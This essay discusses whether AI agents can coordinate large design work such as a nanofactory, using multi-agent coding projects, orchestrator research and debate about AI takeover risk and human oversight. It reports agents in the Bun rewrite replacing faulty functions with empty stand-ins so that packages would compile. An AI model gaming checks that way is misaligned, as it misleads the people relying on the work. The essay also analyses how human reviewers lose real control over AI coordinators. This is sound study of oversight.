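Several hundred agents typically ran at once at the peak of a run, although the headline of software developer Simon Willison's interview with Lin, *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026), credits the browser to "thousands of parallel agents". The agents worked for about a week without human intervention after the start and wrote over a million lines of code. Willison built and ran the browser himself and reported visible faults in a post also titled *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. Cursor had never meant the browser for outside use.

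Lin's team first sent all finished work through one agent that checked and combined it. With hundreds of workers, this agent became a bottleneck, so the team removed it and let workers settle their own conflicts. The team also found it was a mistake to demand flawless code at every step. One typing error could hold up the whole system while many agents rushed to fix it and got in each other's way, as Carlini's agents did with the kernel. The team decided to tolerate a small, steady number of errors and do the final cleanup just before a release.

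The first browser's basic structure could not grow into a full browser, which Lin blamed on the original instructions. In a later run, the agents broke one large program into many self-contained packages. This was a large joint change, since many parts had to change before the whole would work again. The code was badly broken for a while, but the agents had it mostly working again within a few days. Lin doesn't say whether a planner or the human instructions prompted the change, so the run shows that agents can carry out such a change but not that they can see the need for one.

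By July 2026, according to Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, the system could handle about a thousand changes per second at its peak, up from a thousand per hour. Planners began to collide in new ways, unknowingly building the same thing differently or making conflicting changes to the same files. They now had to record their decisions in shared documents, and code that relied on a decision had to link to it. Another agent reconciled documents that contradicted each other.

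Agents had also learned from earlier work not to touch a program's core, even when it needed to change. Lin's team therefore allowed an agent to break the core on purpose and leave a comment explaining why. Everything that relied on the old design then failed to compile, and each agent that met an error could read the comment and update its own part. The two parts in the earlier example could then move from A to B, because one worker would switch and the resulting error would lead the other to follow. The first worker would still have to judge that B was worth the disruption.

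### Why the two projects disagree about planners

Cursor's failed experiment had twenty agents and Carlini's successful one had sixteen, so the number of agents can't explain why only Cursor needed planners. The locks probably explain some of it, because each of Carlini's agents locked only one task, while Cursor's agents all had to wait for the same file. The two experiments also used different models.

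But the more important difference may be that Carlini's agents had a ready-made list of subtasks. Each failing test was a small job with a definite end. When the agents reached the kernel, the list ran out, and they got stuck until Carlini found a way to make a new one. Compilers also have a well-known structure, parts of which he specified at the start. Cursor's agents had to decide more for themselves, and when they worked as equals, they tended to leave the large decisions to each other. This explanation fits both accounts, but neither team ran the same project with and without a planner while keeping everything else fixed.

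In January, Lin wrote that workers could already handle merge conflicts, but in July he wrote that they were bad at it and tended to overwrite the other agent's change or abandon their own. The new system therefore uses a neutral agent to resolve conflicts. The much higher rate of changes could explain the difference between the two accounts. Unlike the bottleneck the team had removed, the neutral agent steps in only when changes conflict, and most work never passes through it.

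In one comparison, the old system produced more than 70,000 conflicts in less than two hours, before Lin's team paused it. The new one produced fewer than a thousand in four hours. Both used the same models, so the improvement came from better procedures, which people had worked out by watching the old system fail. A group of AI workers may therefore need sophisticated coordination procedures but not a very capable coordinator while it runs, provided that people have had time to develop those procedures through failures that did no harm.

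### What the tests already contain

One objection is that both projects relied on design work others had already done. GCC's developers have been improving it since the 1980s, and Carlini's agents could use it to find out which of their files were wrong. That made progress recognisable, as the test at each milestone did in the twelve-decision problem. Browser developers can use large public test suites to check whether a browser follows web standards. Willison called these suites a cheat code for this kind of project. The objection is even stronger when agents translate software from one programming language to another, as with the tool Bun, because a working version exists from the start.

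Chris Lattner, who has created several well-known compilers and programming languages, reviewed Carlini's result. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Willison (2026) highlights his point that AI automates implementation, which makes design more important. If so, the compiler is weak evidence about whether agents can invent a machine. It shows that they can build a known kind of thing when they have a very good way to check it.

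Still, a test provides less than the objection suggests. It can show workers that they have failed, and sometimes where, but they still have to find something that passes. For example, to start up on one family of processors, Linux needs a piece of code no larger than 32 kilobytes, and the agents' compiler produced more than 60. The agents could measure the excess exactly but couldn't find a design that fit, so their compiler called GCC for that step.

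Cursor's July experiment addresses the objection more directly. Lin's team asked the agents to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. The agents had no access to the internet, the program, its source code or its tests. The team graded the result on a suite of millions of database queries that the agents didn't know existed. After four hours, the new system answered between 73% and 85% of the queries correctly, depending on the models, and all four combinations of models eventually reached 100%. The team also inspected the code for cheating, but nobody outside the company appears to have repeated the experiment.

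So agents can build something complicated without the official tests, but these agents had a lot of other help. They could write their own tests from the manual, and the compiler caught many mistakes. The models had very probably learned a lot about databases, and SQLite in particular, from their training data. Lin thinks the right description of what people wanted was the scarce ingredient.

The manual describes a program that exists, so all its requirements must be compatible. If the agents failed to meet two requirements at once, the fault had to be in their design. A specification for a nanofactory, by contrast, might require two things that no machine can do together, and a team that kept failing wouldn't know whether to change the parts or the specification.

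In the cheapest run, a leading model planned and a much cheaper one did the work. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* puts the total cost at $1,339, of which the workers accounted for $411 by Lin's figures. Lin concluded that only a few moments in a large task need the strongest models, mainly the first division of the work, the design decisions and some of the trade-offs. That supports part of the capability premise, because the difficult decisions did fall to the planners. But those planners were commercially available models, and they were rebuilding a known program.

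### When no working version exists

A nanofactory team would have no trusted reference like GCC to test its parts against. The nearest equivalent might be a living cell, which is full of working molecular machines. Biologists can replace one protein in a bacterium and see whether the bacterium still grows, much as Carlini's agents compiled some of the kernel's files with their own compiler and the rest with GCC. This could help with parts that resemble proteins, but it would help much less with Drexler's tiny gearboxes, because no organism has a similar part that they could replace.

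The other obvious candidate is a simulated machine in which a team could test a new part, as aircraft engineers connect a real flight computer to a simulated aeroplane. But a simulation reveals only the effects its makers included. The microscope's lens passed its test in a ray-tracing program, which could not have revealed the heat from the sensor. To be as useful as GCC, a simulation would have to correctly model couplings that nobody has discovered yet, so building it might take much of the hard work. The team would then need physical experiments to find out where it was wrong.

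How much the slowness of physical experiments matters depends on what each one reveals. If a test takes a day, a team could run between about 90 and 730 tests in a row in the three months to two years that Yudkowsky expects to have. That is plenty for a method like the price example, which gets very close in ten rounds, and enough to trace many separate faults by halving. But testing every pair among a thousand parts would take a thousand laboratories working in parallel about 500 days, and testing every group of three would take them 455 years. With slow tests, a coordinator can still adjust small things by trial and error, but it needs to know in advance which parts to change together.

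Some failures also can't be undone. Cursor's browser could stay broken for days because the agents had copies of every earlier version and nobody depended on the new one. A team could study most parts of a nanofactory in sealed containers, where a failure would usually ruin a sample and set the team back a few days. Carlini warns that it is easy to see tests pass and assume the job is done, which he says is rarely true. In a compiler, that mistake leaves another bug to fix. With machines that copy themselves in the open air, a failure in the first full test might leave no chance for a second, so someone would have to predict the result from sealed experiments and simulations reliably enough to justify risking everything.

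## Leaving the coordination to people

Carlini worked out how to split the Linux kernel, and Lin's team designed the procedures that Cursor's agents follow. Someone who accepts that coordination is the hard part could suggest leaving it to people permanently and using AI only for narrow technical work. The coordinator would then be no more dangerous than an ordinary engineering team. The plan would work only if people could coordinate well enough, and soon enough, to design something like a nanofactory.

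### Dragging and dropping atoms

A commenter on *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, the public question thread that ended MIRI's 2021 conversations, was surprised that Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology required a dangerous superintelligence. The commenter agreed that an AI would be dangerous if it had to do everything itself, including inventing the idea of nanotechnology, but thought people could do most of this with the help of a narrow tool.

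The tool, which the commenter called Alpha Quantum, would be a neural network that predicts how almost any arrangement of particles behaves. Physicists know the equations, but solving them exactly soon becomes impossible as particles are added. Even a crude calculation, with ten possible positions per particle along each of three directions, must track 1,000 numbers for one particle, a million for two and 10³⁰ for ten. Developers would train the network to imitate exact simulations of a few particles, then combine several such networks into a larger one, as in Christiano's amplification.

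Designers would drag atoms into place on a screen. To design a motor, they might start with a rough arrangement and choose efficiency as the score. An optimizer would then repeatedly shift the atoms slightly in whatever direction raised the score. For a logic gate (the basic switching element of a computer), it could search for the smallest version that works. Neither calculation uses information about people, so the commenter thought the system should be safe, as long as training hadn't produced a general planner inside the network.

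To make a whole computer, the designers would download an existing chip design and replace each gate with a molecular one. The first physical machine would be a tiny robotic arm, with all its control electronics outside it and of ordinary size. People might build the arm with a scanning tunnelling microscope, which can move single atoms, or out of specially designed proteins. The commenter expected that people could then use the arm to build everything else.

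The computer is the easiest part to coordinate, because a gate does the same job whatever it is made of and chip designers already know how to connect billions of them. Motor designers have no comparable methods to draw on. They have to know what the motor will drive, how hot it will get and what it might stick to, and the optimizer won't account for anything they leave out of the score. The gears and gates are good subtasks for a narrow tool, but people would still have to find many of the interfaces.

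### What the proposal leaves out

Another commenter replied that the proposal skipped the hard steps. They thought that people already have some blueprints for machines of this size, and that the difficulty is assembling the machines. Writing the plan out in more detail would probably reveal more problems like this.

A rough calculation shows that one arm is far too slow for the last step, using the arm to build everything else. A milligram of carbon contains about 5 × 10¹⁹ atoms. An arm that placed a million atoms per second, which would be extraordinarily fast, would need about 1.6 million years to assemble that much. A billion arms could do it in about fourteen hours, so the first arm has to build more arms, and thirty doublings would be enough. But then either every arm repeats the same motions or each one needs its own signals, and the outside electronics that kept the first arm simple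 are no longer enough. Somebody has to redesign the whole system for copying, a coordination problem that the simulator doesn't solve.

The simulator may also be hard to trust. Chemists already use learned approximations of the forces between atoms. A participant in a related discussion described one that was trained on crystals but also worked very well for liquids and gases, and warned that nobody knows how accurate such models are where there are no measurements to check them against. This matters for a nanofactory because it would contain many arrangements of atoms that nobody has ever made.

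Others in the thread worried about what people would do with the results. One asked how nanotechnology would save anyone, given that the plan would also produce much better computers for training AI. Ngo had already said in his emails with Shah and Yudkowsky that plenty of people would be willing to use narrow AI for things that could destroy the world. Having people coordinate the work removes the danger of an AI planner with its own aims, but those people may have bad aims.

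The commenters also disagreed about what Yudkowsky believes. One thought he was claiming only that a superintelligence would be sufficient for nanotechnology. Another was confident that he also considers AGI necessary in practice, because nobody is likely to develop nanotechnology before AGI with any plausible amount of investment. The second claim is a forecast, not a proof of impossibility, so a detailed plan that looked feasible would count against it.

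Soares seems to agree that such a plan would be very important. According to a summary of his views quoted by the same commenter, he thinks that a "sphexish" way to build world-saving nanosystems, if one exists, should immediately become the top priority. The word comes from *Sphex*, a genus of wasps known for repeating a fixed routine. Here it describes work done mostly by reflex, with little strategic choice. Soares doesn't expect this to be feasible, but he considers it one of the least unlikely ways he can name for things to turn out well.

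Even the commenter who criticised the proposal didn't understand why people and narrow AI couldn't perform some pivotal act together. They assumed that Yudkowsky had tried to think of combinations and found none realistic, and suggested that many more people should try and publish what they learned. Without those attempts, outsiders have little basis for judging his conclusion.

### Starting now with human labour

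When someone suggests doing something weak with AGI, Yudkowsky often asks why they don't "start on that right now using humans". For example, when Shah mentioned that AI could help alignment researchers with literature reviews, Yudkowsky replied that if this were enough to save the world, people should already be trying to spend at least $50 million on literature reviews. He added that if they couldn't spend the money usefully, they also couldn't build the data set needed to train a narrow AI to do the reviews. Shah said that spending $50 million on good assistants didn't seem crazy, but agreed that it wasn't the main thing to think about.

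The same test applies to divided design work. If human engineers could coordinate limited AI workers well enough to design a nanofactory, they could presumably hire limited human workers and start today. Since nobody seems close to succeeding this way, perhaps a lack of workers is not the obstacle.

Cheap and fast workers can change what is possible even if the people directing them are no better than before. The simplest change is in cost. A task that takes a billion hours of skilled work costs $50 billion at $50 an hour, which is a good reason not to start it with human labour. At a hundredth of that rate, it would cost $500 million.

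Some tasks also can't be done by any number of people. A clerk who does one multiplication a minute would need about 19 million years to do what a chip performing ten trillion multiplications per second does in one second. Alpha Quantum would be a tool like that chip. Yudkowsky could reply that people should then start building the simulator now, and they should if the plan is good. But the failure of human labour alone doesn't show that people with the simulator would fail too.

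Cheap work can make up for some bad coordination. In the twelve-decision problem, knowing enough to shorten each list of candidates tenfold could make the search a thousand times shorter. If workers become a thousand times cheaper, a coordinator without that knowledge can finish the longer search for what the shorter one used to cost. This works only if a machine can check the attempts, because a person who spent ten minutes judging each of a million attempts would need about 83 years of full-time work.

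The time people spend on decisions limits the whole project in the same way. Suppose a design would take human workers 40 years, including two years when everyone else waits for decisions that only the lead engineers can make. Workers a hundred times faster would reduce the other 38 years to about four and a half months, so the project would take roughly 2.4 years. Even infinitely fast workers couldn't get it below two years, the longest Yudkowsky expects to have. If the decisions took eight years, the plan would fail however fast the workers were.

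### One engineer and 64 agents

The rewrite of Bun shows how little time the decisions can take in a favourable case. Bun is a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, and it consisted of about 535,000 lines of code in the programming language Zig. Its creator wanted to move it to Rust, whose compiler catches many of the memory errors that had troubled Bun's users. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he directed about 64 copies of Claude at a time to do this.

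He made two large decisions himself. The agents would translate the whole program at once, and they would follow its structure so closely that the result looked like a mechanical translation. He then spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express each common pattern in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide for the other agents. He tried the process on three files before running it on all 1,448.

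The full run went wrong within about two minutes because agents sharing the same files used Git commands that interfered with each other's work. Sumner had the commands banned and divided the agents among four working copies of the program. Later, when he asked for all the packages to compile, the agents began replacing faulty functions with empty stand-ins. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that took a paragraph to justify, and the replacements stopped within hours.

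Eleven days after the start, the new program passed all of Bun's tests on six platforms. The models would have cost about $165,000 at list prices, and Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude, so he has an interest in the result. But Willison inspected the copy of Claude Code on his computer in July and found that Anthropic was already shipping the Rust version to users.

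This is impressive evidence that one person can direct a very large amount of AI work, but much weaker evidence that one person could direct the design of something new. The old program supplied the division into files, and its interfaces had been in use for years. The tests, which contained more than a million individual checks, worked on both versions because they were written in a third language. Sumner could direct the work in so little time partly because he and his colleagues had already made most of the design decisions in the years since 2021.

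By Sumner's count, the translation still introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. One was a typical coordination failure. The translated code gave a setting a temporary value, with a comment that a later phase of the work would supply the right one, but that never happened. The number of long file names that Bun could store therefore fell from about 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded that limit. Each step looked reasonable by itself, and no test checked that the steps fit together.

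Sumner also couldn't carefully read a change that added a million lines, so two agents reviewed each piece of code. They saw only the change and looked for reasons it was wrong. He checked that these reviewers were catching real differences and read much of the new code next to the old. Anyone who understood the Zig version could follow the Rust version, so he could judge the Rust code without having written it.

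### Research without a program to copy

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for each question. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the results as if they were reviewing for a leading conference.

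The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People only helped with practical problems, extended a deadline and asked for clearer writing. The authors still firmly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

Most of the failures were in coordination. One agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents began with ambitious hypotheses similar to the authors' own, abandoned them after small and weak experiments, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts and found many of the faults the authors later found. But the reviews mixed serious faults with minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats when they should have redesigned the experiments.

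Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw nearly all the same failures. But they studied only two questions, and the graders had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the papers. Newer models have come out since. The results suggest that people were still valuable in mid-2026 for deciding which direction was worth pursuing and when to give one up. They don't show how much human direction would have been enough to rescue the papers. Someone could test that by giving each agent half an hour a day with an experienced researcher.

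At OpenAI, people supply that direction. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes as a system for well-defined tasks under human direction. By mid-August, research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, but people still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one intervention.

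These are the company's own preliminary measurements. An AI classifier judged whether tasks succeeded, and the intervention figures leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) also points out that an intervention rate doesn't show whether the person understood the code or only noticed a failure and told the agent to try again.

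OpenAI adds that high-level planning accounts for a minimal share of the text its agents produce. That is weak evidence that people do most of the planning, because a short plan can determine a lot of work. For example, a page that divides a project into ten parts might be one ten-thousandth of the final text, but whoever wrote it would have been the coordinator.

### When people can't keep up

OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks. A software company has already had this problem with code review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The study analysed 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before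 accepting.

The company roughly reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests rose by a factor of 3.1, but the number of people reviewing them rose by a factor of only 1.5.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |

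Because the total number of changes had roughly tripled, people were still commenting on more of them than before, perhaps two-thirds more. But the number that no person reviewed had grown about ninefold. The typical reviewer wrote as many reviews with comments per month as before and approved about twice as many changes without comment.

The company also had delays. Changes labelled as written by AI took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance than comparable changes, even though they didn't go through more rounds of revision. People were slowing down some changes and had stopped reviewing others.

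He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality. The share of changes that engineers later had to undo stayed flat or fell slightly. Perhaps the automated reviews were good enough, or the human reviews had never caught much. But such measures miss many defects, as well as design problems that become expensive only years later. The study also covered only one company, which had embraced AI and set no limit on spending, so others may see smaller gains and different problems.

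Research on open-source software suggests the same thing, though less clearly. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made by a person with AI were closed without explicit review, and that contributors with little responsibility for a project got theirs approved faster than its core members did. These may have been easy changes. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a finding that the people involved with AI-written changes often steer the agent rather than independently check the code. It also cites a study of more than 278,000 review conversations in which reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code, so reviewing AI's work may take more effort.

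### Who is coordinating in fact

Suppose the microscope's lead engineer moves to a nanofactory project, where an AI proposes divisions of the work and changes to interfaces. She needs half an hour to understand a proposal, so she can examine sixteen in an eight-hour day. If the AI makes 160 a day and she keeps to that pace, 144 of them wait, the fast workers stand idle, and the project may finish too late to be useful. If she instead spends three minutes on each, she is likely to approve whatever looks sensible.

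If she approves everything, the project goes as it would have gone without her, and the AI is the coordinator. People who hoped to avoid building a powerful AI coordinator may then have built one by accident. Training the AI only on steps that she approves (process-based training) wouldn't help much if her approval no longer depended on understanding them.

She can also move from the first case to the second without deciding to. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who says he barely looks at raw code any more, and an Anthropic employee who says that on some days they have no idea what they have been doing. They also cite a randomized experiment in which programmers who learned a new software library with AI understood it less well and were worse at finding faults. A coordinator who relies on AI for long enough may lose the knowledge she needs to overrule it.

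As a remedy, Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors pick a piece of AI research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from an AI. Those people would have to thoroughly understand its design and behavior, though not why a neural network does everything it does. If they failed, work on that piece would stop until they could explain it. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published scheme for auditing leading AI companies that requires this for work to continue, and they haven't shown that their proposal would work.

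Applied to a design project, such an audit could show whether people were still coordinating, but it would slow them down and make the bottleneck worse. It also requires only that the team understand the work collectively, with some responsible person understanding each important aspect. That might not have been enough for the microscope, because one person could have understood the sensor and another the arm without either realising that the sensor would heat the arm.

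People could save time by examining only the decisions that affect many parts and leaving the rest to AI workers and automatic tests. If an engineer needed a week to understand each new interface, ten engineers could examine about 500 in a year. That would be enough for a nanofactory with a few hundred new interfaces, provided the engineers could tell which decisions affect many parts. If there were ten thousand new interfaces, they would need twenty years or would have to let the AI decide.

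## How capable a coordinator has to be in practice

If people can't examine every interface in time, an AI model will have to make some of the coordinator's decisions. The earlier projects provide little evidence about how strong that model has to be. An ordinary program coordinated the million-step puzzle, and the agents that wrote the C compiler had no planner. Cursor's cheapest run combined a strong planner with cheap workers, which shows that this combination can work but not how weak the planner could have been. In late 2025, researchers at the chip maker NVIDIA and the Japanese company Sakana AI tried the opposite, training small models to coordinate much larger ones.

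### Small coordinators with large workers

Su, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ToolOrchestra*, trained a coordinator with 8 billion parameters. Parameters are the values that developers adjust in training, and their number is the usual measure of a language model's size. In each of up to 50 turns, the coordinator reasons about the problem, calls a tool or another model, and reads the reply. The tools include web search and a program that runs code, and the other models range from small ones that specialise in mathematics to GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model. In training, the coordinator earned a reward only if the final answer was right. The reward was higher if it had spent less money and time and used the tools the user preferred.

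Sakana AI built two coordinators. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them, a model with 7 billion parameters called the Conductor. It reads a question and writes a plan of up to five steps. For each step, it writes an instruction, picks a worker, and decides whether that worker will see the earlier answers. It can choose from seven workers: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, and four open models with 27 or 32 billion parameters (one model appears twice, with and without extended reasoning). In training, a plan scored zero if the software couldn't read it, half a point if it was readable but led to a wrong answer, and a full point if it led to the right answer. The training used 960 problems and two graphics chips.

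The other coordinator, *TRINITY* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), is smaller still. It adds a small layer to a model of 0.6 billion parameters. At each turn, this layer uses the model's internal state to pick one of the same seven workers and assign it one of three roles. The worker either plans the approach (as the Thinker), carries out a step or checks the result. The process stops when a checker accepts the answer or after five turns. Xu and colleagues adjusted fewer than 20,000 values, using an evolutionary method that tries many slightly different versions and moves towards the ones that score best.

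| Coordinator | Parameters | Test | Score with the coordinator | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolOrchestra | 8 billion | Humanity's Last Exam | 37.1 | 35.1 |
| ToolOrchestra | 8 billion | FRAMES | 76.3 | 74.0 |
| ToolOrchestra | 8 billion | τ²-Bench | 80.2 | 77.7 |
| Conductor | 7 billion | GPQA Diamond | 87.5 | 84.8 |
| Conductor | 7 billion | AIME 2025 | 93.3 | 90.8 |
| Conductor | 7 billion | LiveCodeBench | 83.9 | 82.9 |
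| TRINITY | 0.6 billion | LiveCodeBench | 86.2 | 83.8 |

Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA Diamond consist of expert-level academic questions, and each FRAMES question requires facts from several Wikipedia articles. In τ²-Bench, a model handles customer service for an airline, a shop or a telephone company. AIME is a mathematics competition, and LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems. The best single model was Gemini 2.5 Pro on GPQA Diamond and GPT-5 on all others.

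Most of the improvements are small. AIME has 30 questions, so a gain of 2.5 points is less than one question, averaged over repeated runs. The Conductor answered about five more of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions correctly. On τ²-Bench, OpenAI reports a score of 84.2 for GPT-5, higher than the coordinator's 80.2, but Su and colleagues couldn't reproduce it and got 77.7. The cost saving is clearer. On the first two tests in the table, their coordinator cost an average of 9.2 cents per problem, compared with 30.2 cents for GPT-5 with search and a code runner.

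So a coordinator can be far weaker than its workers and still do slightly better than the best of them. These results would refute the capability premise if it meant that every coordinator must be about as capable as a direct solver. But the workers included some of the strongest models of the time, and the plan to divide a dangerous design task is supposed to work without such models. Suppose the microscope's lead engineer knew no optics or electronics but could telephone an instrument maker who could design the whole microscope. She might do well just by knowing when to call him, and we would learn nothing from this about how she would do with four narrow specialists instead.

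### Choosing workers and writing subtasks

Routing means choosing which model should answer a question. A coordinator can learn to route by tracking which workers tend to succeed at which kinds of question. Dividing a problem is a different skill, because the coordinator has to find pieces that workers can solve separately.

To measure how much each skill contributed, Nielsen and colleagues trained a second version of the Conductor that could still choose the workers and decide who saw whose answers, but couldn't write subtasks. Every worker instead received the same instruction, to solve the user's question. For this comparison they limited each answer to 4,096 tokens and set the workers' reasoning to the minimum.

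| System | Average of four tests | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Best single worker | 64.1 | 57.5 |
| Conductor without subtasks | 70.5 | 58.6 |
| Full Conductor | 72.4 | 64.3 |

On average, about three-quarters of the gain remained without any subtasks. Some of this gain probably came from extra computation, since the Conductor's plans had about three steps and a single worker answered only once. With five times the token limit, Gemini's average rose to 67.6, closing about two-fifths of the gap.

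In programming, by contrast, most of the gain came from writing subtasks. Nielsen and colleagues explain that programming problems have many constraints and formatting rules, so careful instructions matter more. Writing such instructions is a useful ability in a coordinator, but it is closer to writing a clear specification than to finding a new way to split a problem.

The Conductor was also tested with GPT-5 as every worker, so it could not route steps to different models. On AIME, GPQA Diamond and another programming test, it averaged 69.8 with this setup and 72.9 when it could use all seven models, while GPT-5 alone averaged 68.6. Most of its advantage over GPT-5 on these tests therefore came from having different models to choose from.

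Routing might also explain TRINITY's results. Xu and colleagues calculated the score of an ideal router, which picks a worker that answers correctly whenever there is one. TRINITY came close to this score on three of four tests, but a system that solved problems none of its workers could solve alone might have exceeded it. A simple classifier could also use the small model's internal state to identify, with perfect accuracy, which of the four tests a question came from. Much of the coordinator's skill could therefore consist of recognising a programming problem and sending it to a model that is good at programming.

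Passing the work between models evidently also helped, at least when one model could find a mistake that another had made. When Xu and colleagues raised the maximum number of turns from two to six, TRINITY's score on LiveCodeBench rose from 82.3 to 86.3.

### When a worker does the planning

The coordinator in TRINITY is a small model that never writes a plan. The software discards any text it produces, and when a problem needs dividing, the small model asks a worker to do it as the Thinker. The small model therefore does only part of the coordinating, and GPT-5 or Gemini may do another part. The results that Xu and colleagues report are consistent with the view that choosing the subtasks takes a powerful model.

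The planning mattered little on these tests, though. Without the Thinker role, TRINITY's average fell from 70.4 to 68.7, and on one test its score rose slightly. Most of the problems were probably short enough for a strong model to solve without a separate plan.

The Conductor does write its own subtasks, but it can leave the difficult part to a worker. In one example, the problem is to count the stretches of a list that contain every distinct value in the list. The Conductor asks one model to develop an efficient algorithm and another to write it in Python, a sensible division that would suit almost any programming problem. The hard part is finding the algorithm, and the Conductor gives no hint of how to do that. For LiveCodeBench, it learned to have Gemini and Claude plan and GPT-5 write the final program, which worked far better than having GPT-5 plan.

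Nielsen and colleagues also helped the coordinator learn what a plan looks like by putting four examples in its prompt. These were successful plans from earlier training runs, all for other kinds of problem. A version trained without them scored 54.9 on LiveCodeBench, lower than GPT-5 on its own.

NVIDIA's results show how much a weak model can gain by calling stronger ones. Before its training as a coordinator, the 8-billion-parameter model scored only 4.7 on Humanity's Last Exam with search and a code runner. When it could also call other models, it scored 30.6, and across the three tests it called GPT-5 an average of six times per problem. Training then raised the score to 37.1 and reduced the average number of GPT-5 calls to 1.6. So about four-fifths of the improvement came from access to stronger models, before any training in coordination. The training was valuable, but it mostly taught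 the model when to call other models and which ones to call.

### Training and strength

In several comparisons, a large model did worse as a coordinator than a small one. When Su and colleagues had GPT-5 coordinate the same tools and models as the small coordinator, it scored 21.2 on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 35.1 when it had only search and a code runner. As coordinator, it delegated much of the work to GPT-5-mini, a cheaper and weaker model. Nielsen and colleagues replaced the Conductor with GPT-5, which scored 67.4 on LiveCodeBench when coordinating the three strongest workers and 82.9 when working alone. Gemini scored only slightly higher as the coordinator, at 70.3.

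Xu and colleagues also tried Gemini as a coordinator. They report its average as 64.1 in the text, but the scores in their table average 53.8, so one of the figures must be wrong. Both figures are below TRINITY's 70.4.

These results don't show how much a coordinator's strength matters, because the small models had trained for the job with these workers and the large ones had only received instructions. GPT-5 had no chance to learn from experience that Claude Sonnet 4 was weak at LiveCodeBench, whereas the Conductor learned this kind of thing from hundreds of problems. Testing the effect of strength would require giving the small and large models the same training. Even without this training, Gemini matched the Conductor on AIME and GPQA Diamond.

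Nielsen and colleagues compared Conductors with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. By the end of training, both chose the same workers about equally often. The larger one still scored higher on LiveCodeBench, which Nielsen and colleagues attribute to its better instructions. A very small model could apparently learn to route as well as a larger one, but not to write subtasks as well. This gives the capability premise a little support, because writing subtasks is the part of the job most like dividing a design. However, we can't tell from one comparison between two small models whether the benefit continues until the coordinator is as capable as a direct solver or levels off long before.

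The training method may also be hard to use for new technology. All three coordinators learned from problems with known answers, and the Conductor needed 960 of them. A nanofactory team wouldn't have that many solved nanofactory problems, so it would have to train a coordinator on other engineering tasks and hope that the skill transferred. There is some evidence of transfer, since the Conductor had never trained on GPQA Diamond or AIME problems. In tests by Su and colleagues, NVIDIA's coordinator also beat the alternatives when given models it hadn't used before, scoring 22.0 on Humanity's Last Exam against 17.8 for the next best. But moving from one set of exam questions to another is a much smaller step than moving from exam questions to an unfamiliar kind of machine.

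### What coordination costs

A coordinator also uses resources and can make the result worse. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from June 2025, describes the system behind Claude's Research feature. A lead agent splits a question among subagents, which search in parallel. According to ZenML's *Building production multi agent research systems with Claude*, a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone in Anthropic's internal tests. If Opus 4 had scored 40%, for example, the team would have scored about 76%.

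The team also used about fifteen times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and ZenML reports that token use explained 80% of the variance in performance. Dividing the work may therefore have helped mainly by letting the system read and write much more text, which would still be a real benefit because one agent can hold only a limited amount at a time. But the comparison changed the number of agents, the mix of models and the amount of computation at once, so it can't show how much the lead agent's intelligence contributed.

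Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, controlled for more of this by keeping the tools, instructions and amount of computation the same. They compared five arrangements: a single agent, agents that work independently, agents that talk to each other, agents under a central coordinator, and a mixture of the last two. They tested 260 configurations on six kinds of task, using models from three companies.

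The best arrangement depended on the task. In financial analysis, central coordination raised performance by 80.8% over a single agent. In web browsing, agents that talked to each other did 9.2% better. But in a planning game where each step had to satisfy constraints left by earlier ones, every arrangement with several agents did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

Differences in coupling could explain these results. Agents may be able to answer a financial question by looking up separate figures and then combining them. In the planning game, each agent needs to know what the others have done, and has to learn it from short, incomplete messages. The fixed amount of computation makes this worse. If five agents share 100,000 tokens equally, an agent that spends 5,000 of its 20,000 on messages has only 15,000 left for its own part.

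The fixed budget is probably too strict a test of the plan to divide a design task. The plan's defenders expect workers to be cheap, so they could use many times as many tokens as a single agent would, as Anthropic did. More tokens would let each agent think for longer, but it still wouldn't know which facts about the other parts it was missing. The planning results are therefore a warning about closely coupled designs, but they don't estimate how much a well-funded project would lose.

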